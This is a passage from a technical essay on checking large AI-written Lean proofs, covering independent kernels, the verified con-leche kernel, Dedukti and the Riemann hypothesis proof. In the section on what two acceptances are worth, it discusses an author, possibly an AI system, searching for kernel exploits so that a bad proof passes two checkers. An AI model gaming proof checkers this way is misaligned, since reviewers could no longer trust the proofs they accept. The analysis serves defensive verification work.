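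Whether nanoda's catches answer the first part of the objection depends on what counts as detecting an error. Someone could run nanoda on a submitted proof, see it fail, and so discover a bug in the official kernel. Or someone could find the bug another way, write an exploit, and then run nanoda on it. The catches in de Moura's postmortem and the August release notes seem to be of the second kind, since they all began with a search of the kernel for bugs. On this record, then, Paulson's claim about what had happened in practice still stands.

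His conclusion that a second checker is useless is harder to defend. Until 2026 hardly anyone was writing proofs that exploited kernel bugs, so an independent checker had almost nothing to catch in use. The later exploits give a better idea of how one would handle such a proof. In the table above, nanoda rejected the exploits for the universe bug and the cache bug, both of which threatened people who relied on the official kernel alone, but it accepted the one about propositions. In the Collatz case, the result depended on whether the user had updated nanoda that week. Nanoda's record is mixed, but using it is much better than having no second checker.

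Paulson is right about where the bugs were. The Collatz, cache and proposition bugs all involved inductive types, which HOL Light's kernel does not have built in. Proof terms are less clearly to blame. The hol2dk tool described earlier records HOL Light's proofs without adding to its few basic rules, although the recordings are huge. Lean keeps its proofs shorter by building more into its kernel. So the choice seems to be between large proofs and a large kernel, and a system can store proofs either way.

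Lean's logic doesn't require every kind of inductive type to be built in, either. Paulson admits he isn't sure why systems like Lean can't construct recursion from something more basic. In August Breitner announced lean-inductive-models, a tool that can construct any Lean inductive type from five very simple ones and prove the type's computation rules as ordinary Lean theorems. It caught both exploits of the cache bug. The tool performs the kind of construction Paulson recommends, in a system that stores proof terms.

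### What two acceptances are worth

Two checkers let through far fewer bad proofs than one if their errors are independent. Suppose each wrongly accepts one bad proof in 1,000 (an invented rate). Out of a million bad proofs, the first would accept 1,000 and the second would accept one in 1,000 of those, so on average one would pass both.

Now suppose that a fifth of each checker's errors come from code they share. Of the 1,000 bad proofs that each accepts, 200 are the same. Each checker's other 800 errors are still independent, and on average fewer than one of them gets past both checkers. So about 201 bad proofs pass both, roughly 200 times as many as before. A third checker with the same shared code would still accept the 200.

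Nobody has measured such rates for Lean's checkers. The calculation also assumes that bad proofs turn up at random, so the rates would mean little if a proof's author were looking for a way past both checkers. An author who already has a working exploit can use it every time, for any theorem, even if very few bad proofs in general would get past both.

Finding a bad proof that passes both checkers may also be much easier than the error rates suggest. If each checker had an independent error rate of one in 1,000, an author trying bad proofs at random would need about a million attempts to get one past both. But the Collatz bug left part of the proof unchecked by the official kernel. An author could take about 1,000 attempts to find such a gap, then about 1,000 more to vary its contents until the second checker also accepted the proof. The total would be only about 2,000 attempts because the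 author could do the two searches one after the other. According to the release notes for Lean 4.32.2, this type of bug let one proof exploit both the kernel and an unrelated bug in another checker.

Some bugs are harder to combine. The cache exploits depended on a recursor that the official kernel had built wrongly, and a kernel that builds its own recursor does not inherit the error. To get past both kernels, the author would need a flaw in how the second one builds recursors, and that flaw would have to affect the same definition.

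The strength of agreement as evidence also depends on which checkers the author could run. If an AI system tries thousands of proofs against the official kernel and nanoda and submits one that both accept, they may agree only because the system searched for such a proof. Acceptance by a checker that the system had no access to is better evidence. So is acceptance by a version released after the proof was finished, since it may include fixes for bugs that the author knew about. Storing proofs makes these later checks possible. Anyone who kept Kumar's file could re-check it a week later with an updated nanoda and find the problem.

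So far, deliberate searches of this kind have come from people looking for bugs. Breitner has not seen an AI agent exploit Lean without being asked, and he says the apparent examples were publicity stunts. If he is right, the existing AI-written proofs are more like the random case. Such proofs would also have been unlikely to trigger the Collatz bug or those from OpenAI's first search by chance, because reaching them took a metaprogram. Acceptance by two checkers is then good evidence against a kernel error. That could change if developers reward a model for any proof that the same two checkers accept.

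### Would Dedukti have rejected the Collatz proof?

Dedukti is not among the Arena's 36 checkers, so there is no test result for it. The answer below is inferred from Dedukti's typing rules, and confirming it would require translating the exploit.

Dedukti would probably have rejected the proof. A Lean inductive type becomes a set of constants in Dedukti, with rewrite rules for its recursor. Dedukti does not generate an auxiliary type for nested definitions. It checks the complete type of every constant, including arguments that nothing else uses. The badly typed expression in Kumar's proof was in the type of one of these constants, so Dedukti would have checked it.

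This assumes that the translator copies the bad expression exactly. The expression was a projection that named the wrong kind of structure. If the translator ignored the name and chose the projection that fits the value, it would repair the expression without reporting the change, and Dedukti would accept that constant. The proof would probably still fail at a later step that needed the expression to have the wrong type, but this is less certain.

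Dedukti would also have had a good chance of stopping the cache exploits. In those exploits, the recursor's computation rule did not fit the recursor's type, and Dedukti tests every rewrite rule for this kind of mismatch. Lean's developers added a similar test to their kernel in August as an extra defence.

Dedukti would miss some other errors. Suppose a user defines a type T whose members are built from functions that turn any member of T into a proof of falsehood. This leads to much the same contradiction as the earlier rule that identified a proposition with its own negation, so Lean's kernel has a check that forbids such definitions. Dedukti has no such check and would accept the constants and rules for T because they are all well typed. If a bug in Lean's kernel let T through, a translator that relied on the kernel's check would carry the contradiction into Dedukti. The same could happen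 with the bug about propositions. Lean's logic restricts which types a user may extract data from, and the encoding or the translator would have to enforce that restriction because Dedukti does not do so itself.

nanoda once had a bug that came from trusting the rules in a proof file. A checker is supposed to construct the rules for each recursor itself and compare them with those in the file. As Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nat-rec-rules"* explains, this bug can arise when a checker compares the file's rules with themselves, so that they always match. nanoda accepted a false rule for the natural numbers until Bailey's project fixed it. A Dedukti translator that copies recursor rules from Lean's output has no comparison to get wrong, but it relies on those rules in the same way. Dedukti's type test would catch many bad ones, and probably this one, since the false rule returned the result for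 0 where the result for a larger number belonged.

A safer translator would generate the rules from the definition and confirm that Lean allows the definition. Another option is to run lean-inductive-models first. Dedukti would then need trusted rules for only the five basic types and could check everything built from them as ordinary proofs.

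## Choosing between Dedukti, a second Lean kernel and a verified kernel

Dedukti is not yet a practical choice for a Lean proof of many millions of lines. Nobody has reported using Lean2dk, which translates Lean proofs to Dedukti, on anything near that size. The proof's owner can already run a second Lean kernel or a verified one, which remove different things from the trusted base. Either may finish in minutes on a large machine.

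### A second kernel

A second kernel such as nanoda, which is written in Rust, guards against errors in the official kernel and in Lean's compiler and runtime, but not against flaws in Lean's logic or mistakes that both kernels share.

This protection is cheap. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"* gives figures for the whole of Mathlib, whose exported proofs take up 5.9 gigabytes:

| Checker | Language | Processor time | Memory |
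|---|---|---|---|
| Official kernel | C++ | 33.7 minutes | 9.9 GB |
| lean4lean | Lean | 40.3 minutes | 9.9 GB |
| con-leche | Lean | 17.0 minutes | 4.9 GB |
| nanoda | Rust | 16.0 minutes | 5.9 GB |
| con-ron | Rust | 9.6 minutes | 4.2 GB |
| nano-lean | Rust | 1.1 minutes | 5.0 GB |

The Arena calculates these times from the number of instructions each checker executed, so a checker that uses several threads finishes sooner than its listed time.

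There are also many more kernels to choose from than a year ago. The Arena had five checkers in February 2026, according to a Lean Zulip post by Breitner, and 36 by late November. Some are new designs, such as kiota, which Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "kiota"* describes as a Rust kernel written from scratch, with no code from nanoda. It accepts Mathlib but declines the Navier–Stokes and Euler test, meaning it stops without a verdict.

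AI can now write a whole kernel. A reviewer could have one written privately, so that a proof's author could not search it for bugs beforehand. A new kernel needs a lot of testing, though. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"* describes a kernel written entirely by an AI agent as "sound-by-construction on what it accepts", but that kernel accepted two of the Arena's invalid proofs.

### con-leche, a kernel with a consistency proof

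Claude also wrote con-leche, this time with a machine-checked proof about the kernel. Breitner supervised the work closely at the Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean. De Moura calls con-leche the first Lean kernel written in Lean and proved consistent.

An environment is the full list of definitions, axioms and theorems that a checker has accepted. It is consistent if it contains no proof of falsehood. The theorem is that every environment con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, which assigns a set to each type and assigns each term a member of its type's set. Propositions are types too. A true proposition gets a set with one member, its proof, and a false proposition gets the empty set. The model would have to assign a proof of falsehood a member of the empty set, which has none, so no environment con-leche accepts can contain such a proof.

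Besides ruling out contradictions, the model interprets Lean's functions as functions between sets and Lean's natural numbers as the usual ones, so an accepted theorem about numbers is true of the numbers in set theory. The theorem that every accepted environment has a model also limits which axioms con-leche can accept. For example, it cannot accept an environment with the axiom 0 = 1, because no such environment has a model.

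con-leche's theorem gives a stronger guarantee than a second kernel does, because it covers every possible proof, including one that an AI system found by trying thousands of variations against con-leche itself. nanoda's record only shows how it handled the bad proofs that people have tried. The theorem also addresses doubts about whether Lean's rules are sound, which running more unverified kernels can't do.

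The theorem assumes that the set theory behind the model is consistent. con-leche follows a model by Mario Carneiro, whose earlier work, according to *Lean4Lean*, needed ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, plus n inaccessible cardinals for every number n. An inaccessible cardinal is an infinite size so large that the sets below it satisfy all of ZFC by themselves. Lean, like Rocq, has an infinite series of universes, and these cardinals supply sets big enough to interpret them. Any one proof uses only finitely many universes. Some such assumption is unavoidable because, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Lean can prove its own consistency without one only if it is inconsistent.

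Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche, so a bug in that kernel could have let a faulty proof through. Checking the same proof with other kernels can reduce this risk. The Lean Kernel Arena's test suite includes a 669-megabyte export named con-leche, which is apparently the checker's own development. nanoda, lean4lean, kiota and the official kernel all accept it. con-leche accepts it too, but that isn't evidence of its correctness, because a checker that accepted everything would also accept this proof.

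More kernels would not help if Lean's logic were contradictory. Every statement would then have a valid Lean proof, including the statement that con-leche is consistent. Evidence that the logic is consistent therefore has to come from outside Lean. Carneiro's earlier consistency proof is one source, though it dates from Lean 3 and Lean 4 has added features since. Breitner's team has also published an outline of con-leche's proof, which mathematicians can judge like any other argument. Someone also has to read the theorem's formal statement to check that it defines "accepts" and "model" correctly.

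De Moura reports that con-leche executes 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel on Mathlib and takes about 100 seconds with eight threads, so the proof did not make it slow. But a checker can be consistent without accepting every valid proof. con-leche declined six of the Arena's 150 valid tests, including a large development named cedar, and three of the 97 invalid ones. It gave no wrong answers on the rest.

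### con-ron and errors in the compiler

con-leche is a Lean program, so it still depends on Lean's compiler and runtime. An error in Lean's library for large numbers, for example, could make con-leche accept a false theorem even though its algorithm is correct.

To guard against this, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into a Rust program called con-ron. It comes with a proof that it refines con-leche's algorithm, meaning that whenever con-ron accepts a proof, the algorithm would accept it too. The proof uses Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust programs in Lean. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) uses Aeneas with a tool called Charon to convert Rust code into Lean definitions, and then proves theorems about those definitions. A mistake in the conversion could mean that a theorem describes a slightly different program. con-ron's trusted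 base includes this conversion as well as the Rust compiler and runtime.

Running both kernels protects against an error in either compiler, because the same error is very unlikely to occur in both. It does not protect against a flaw in the consistency proof, which both kernels rely on. The kernels also share their limitations, and in the Arena con-ron declined the same numbers of valid and invalid tests as con-leche.

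lean4lean may soon join them as a third verified kernel. In October de Moura expected its verification to take a few more months. Breitner mentions rumours in December that AI had finished the missing theory, but nobody had published it. Because lean4lean follows the official kernel's code so closely, its proof would also say a good deal about the official kernel's design.

### Candle

HOL Light has had a verified version, Candle, since 2022. Paulson calls it "the ultimate" choice for someone whose main concern is soundness. Its developers used another proof assistant, HOL4, to prove that every theorem Candle produces is true in a set-theoretic model of higher-order logic. Candle runs on CakeML, an implementation of ML with a verified compiler, so the proof also covers the machine code. con-leche's proof covers only the Lean source code, and the Lean developers only plan to verify parts of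 their compiler.

Candle can't check Lean proofs. A Lean user would first have to translate the proof into higher-order logic, which lacks Lean's universes and its types that depend on values. But for someone who has not yet commissioned the proof, Candle is a reason to ask for it in HOL Light, if HOL Light's libraries cover the subject.

### A checker that proved each step in set theory

Before con-leche, Breitner tried a design much closer to a logical framework. The program would not need a proof that it was correct in general. Instead it would justify everything it did on each particular proof, in a simpler logic. On July 30 he asked Claude to modify nanoda so that it contained a small LCF-style kernel for set theory. Write [e] for the set that represents a Lean expression e. The modified checker had two obligations:

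- Whenever it found that e has type t, it also had to prove [e] ∈ [t].
- Whenever it reduced e to e′, or decided that they were equal by computation, it also had to prove [e] = [e′].

Take the function that adds 1 to a natural number, applied to 2:

```
(fun x : ℕ => x + 1) 2
```

Lean's kernel β-reduces (λx. x + 1) 2 to 2 + 1 without further justification. In set theory, the function is the set of pairs (0, 1), (1, 2), (2, 3) and so on, and applying it to 2 means finding the pair that starts with 2. To prove that the two expressions are equal, the checker must first establish that 2 is in the function's domain.

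It is easy to show that the number 2 is in a function's domain, but in general the checker might know only that the whole application belongs to some set, such as ℕ. This does not show that the argument is in the domain. By a common convention, applying a function outside its domain gives the empty set, and the usual construction of the natural numbers also defines 0 as the empty set. A meaningless application can therefore be a member of ℕ, and β-reducing it could change its value.

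In an ordinary type system, a well-typed application always has a suitable argument. Breitner could not use this fact, because the program was meant to avoid assuming that Lean's type system was sound. The checker therefore had to infer the types of the function's body and the argument again before reducing. Breitner calls such extra work the "certification tax". The checker also had to build the set-theoretic statements, which were sometimes very large, and carry them from step to step.

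After a few weeks it could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but Breitner concluded that it would never be efficient enough for practical use. He abandoned it without announcing it and later published the code for the record.

Dedukti would avoid some of this overhead, because it β-reduces terms itself and needs no proof of those steps. But where Lean treats two terms as equal and the encoding's rewrite rules don't, the translator has to supply a proof, which brings back the overhead. Breitner's experience therefore suggests measuring how often a Lean proof relies on such equalities before starting a large translation, but it doesn't show that Dedukti would be too slow.

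Dedukti and a second Lean kernel also require extra work for every proof. Claude had to prove con-leche consistent only once, and each later check takes no more work than with an ordinary kernel. This advantage of verified kernels grows with the size of the proofs.

### Building inductive types from five simple ones

One part of the abandoned checker survived as lean-inductive-models. Breitner needed proofs that the computation rules for nested inductive types were valid in set theory, so he extended the construction that Lean's kernel already used for them. Consider a tree in which every node holds a list of trees:

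```
inductive Tree
  | node : List Tree → Tree
```

One can replace this with two types that refer to each other:

```
mutual
inductive Tree
  | node : Forest → Tree
inductive Forest
  | nil  : Forest
  | cons : Tree → Forest → Forest
end
```

`Forest` replaces `List Tree`. The tool proves, as ordinary Lean theorems, that recursion on the replacement follows the rules of the original type. Further constructions reduce every inductive type to five: equality, quotients, a type with a single member, pairs whose second part may depend on the first, and the natural numbers.

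A Dedukti translation would then need trusted rules only for these five types, but a rule the kernel used to apply by computation may now be only a theorem. The translation can insert the theorem wherever a proof relied on the computation, which makes the proof longer. Alternatively, it can keep the rewrite rule in Dedukti and use the theorem as evidence that the rule is true. This keeps proofs short, but the theorem does not show that the rewrite rules are confluent or that they terminate.

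An earlier version of the tool could also replace a definition that works at every universe level with separate copies for specific levels. Breitner removed this feature, but it might be useful for translation, because the conservativity theorem for Felicissimo and Winterhalter's encoding of Rocq's universes covers only specific levels, and an encoding of Lean might have the same restriction.

Running the tool on a large library seems practical. The Arena lists a checker called ind-models, presumably based on the tool, that uses only 7% more processor time than the official kernel to check Mathlib.

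### Checking the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, 17 million lines long. By 22:05 UTC that evening, Sutherland had recorded these results:

| Checker | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Official kernel, on the compiled files | Accepted all 175,187 modules | Finished about 18:17 |
| nanoda | Accepted | 27 min 42 s on 80 threads |
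| con-leche, development version | Accepted | 3 min 15 s on 64 threads |
| lean4lean, on the compiled files | Accepted all modules | Finished about 21:55 |
| con-leche and con-ron, as shipped with Lean 4.36.0 | Declined | |
| lean4lean, as shipped with Lean 4.36.0 | Could not read the older core library | |
| Official kernel, on the exported proof | Still running | Single thread |

Neither verified kernel in the Lean release could check the proof, because it uses an inductive type that neither supported. The successful con-leche run used newer source code, which takes about two minutes to build. Sutherland recorded the exact version and ran it in `--verified` mode. Anyone who builds a development version should do the same, and confirm that the consistency proof covers that version.

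lean4lean stopped on five modules because they asked the kernel for long calculations that exceeded its default limit on steps. It accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit. Calculations like these would be a problem for Dedukti too.

nanoda took more than eight times as long as con-leche, although the two need similar processor time for Mathlib. con-leche probably makes better use of a large number of threads.

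The remaining results came the next day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) lists the official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several third-party checkers written in other languages among those that had examined the exported proof. Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same export. The communities declared "full confidence" in the proof about a day after its release.

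Two verified kernels had therefore accepted the proof, as had several unverified ones. Unlike the Collatz disproof, the proof does not depend on an unverified kernel being free of bugs. Someone who still doubts it would have to find a fault in the formal statement, the set theory, the consistency proof or the machines.

### A procedure for large Lean proofs

The same steps work for other large Lean proofs:

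1. Use comparator to build the submission in a sandbox, export it and compare it with a trusted challenge file, as the Lean Language Reference recommends for high-risk cases.
2. Run `lake check --paranoid`. Plain `lake check`, which Lean has included since version 4.35.0, exports a project and rechecks it with a stripped-down official kernel inside a sandbox. The paranoid mode adds nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron. It also runs a version of the official kernel that stops when it detects memory corruption, which might otherwise lead to a wrong answer.
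3. Use current versions of every checker. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) lists three soundness issues that AI testing had uncovered, all fixed in that one release.
4. Find out why any checker declined or rejected the proof.
5. Keep the export, its checksum and the version of each checker. Other people can then confirm that they have the same file, and run later kernels on it.

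`lake check` does not replace the first step. It rechecks whatever the project proves, and the project may prove the wrong theorem.

This procedure needs a machine with a lot of storage and memory. The Riemann hypothesis export takes up 61.6 gigabytes, and Sutherland advises having about 100 gigabytes of memory to run comparator on it, or 50 for con-leche alone. If export size and memory use grow in proportion to the number of lines, the export for the 50-million-line Courtade–Kumar repository would be about 180 gigabytes, and con-leche would need roughly 150 gigabytes of memory. The export for a billion-line library would take up 3.6 terabytes.

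De Moura says the current approach does not scale to developments of this size. The Lean FRO is working on a more compact binary format and incremental checking, which would let an external kernel recheck only what has changed. For now, reviewers can expect the procedure to work at 17 million lines but should treat 50 million as untested.

Lean's developers are also simplifying its logic to make kernels easier to write, so Breitner has to update con-leche and its proof to match. Anyone maintaining a Dedukti encoding of Lean would have to keep up with these changes too.

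### When a framework is worth its price

A contradiction in Lean's logic would carry over into its Dedukti encoding, so con-leche is the better answer to doubts about the logic itself.

Unlike running more Lean kernels, using the framework makes it possible to change a proof's logic after translation. A tool can list which of Lean's features the translated proof uses. If the proof doesn't need the strongest ones, someone may be able to convert it to a weaker theory, or export it to a system such as Rocq and have that system's kernel check it under its own rules.

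Dedukti can also receive proofs from several systems. Suppose a company has a compiler verified in Rocq, an operating system verified in Isabelle and an application that an AI system verified in Lean. A kernel for each system could recheck each proof, but none of them could check that the theorems are compatible, for example that the compiler's model of memory matches the operating system's. If all three proofs were in Dedukti, someone could state and check that connection. The Rocq and Isabelle translators are currently too incomplete for this.

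Using Dedukti requires building and auditing an encoding and a translator, and it adds checking time for every proof. This is hard to justify for a single Lean theorem that con-leche can check in a few minutes. It makes more sense for a theorem that users of several systems need, or for a result assembled from proofs in different systems, as the Kepler project once planned.

con-leche's own consistency proof may be the best candidate of all. If the export named con-leche is that proof, it is about a ninth of the size of Mathlib's and about a ninetieth of the size of the Riemann hypothesis export. A successful check in Dedukti would mean that con-leche's guarantee no longer depended on any Lean kernel, and every proof that con-leche checks would benefit. Lean's logic would still be in the trusted base for that one proof, unless someone could move it to another logic.

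Every choice in the table below leaves the formal statement and the hardware in the trusted base.

| Situation | Choice | What it removes from the trusted base | What remains | Use on very large proofs today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine check of a Lean project | `lake check` | Code that runs while the project builds | Official kernel, its runtime, Lean's logic | Yes, but slow |
| Doubts about the official kernel | nanoda, or another kernel with different ancestry | Errors that only the official kernel has | Shared errors, Lean's logic | Yes, at 17 million lines |
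| The author may have searched for kernel bugs, or Lean's logic is in doubt | con-leche | Kernel programming errors, flaws in Lean's rules | Set theory, the consistency proof, Lean's compiler and runtime | Yes, at 17 million lines |
| Doubts about the compiler or runtime as well | con-leche and con-ron | Also errors in only one of the two compilers or runtimes | Set theory, the consistency proof | Yes, at 17 million lines |
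| A proof in HOL Light | Candle | Kernel and compiler errors | Set theory, HOL4's check of Candle's proof | Does not check Lean proofs |
| Proofs from several systems, or a theorem needed in another system | Dedukti | The original kernels | Encodings, Dedukti, the translation of statements | Not for Lean |
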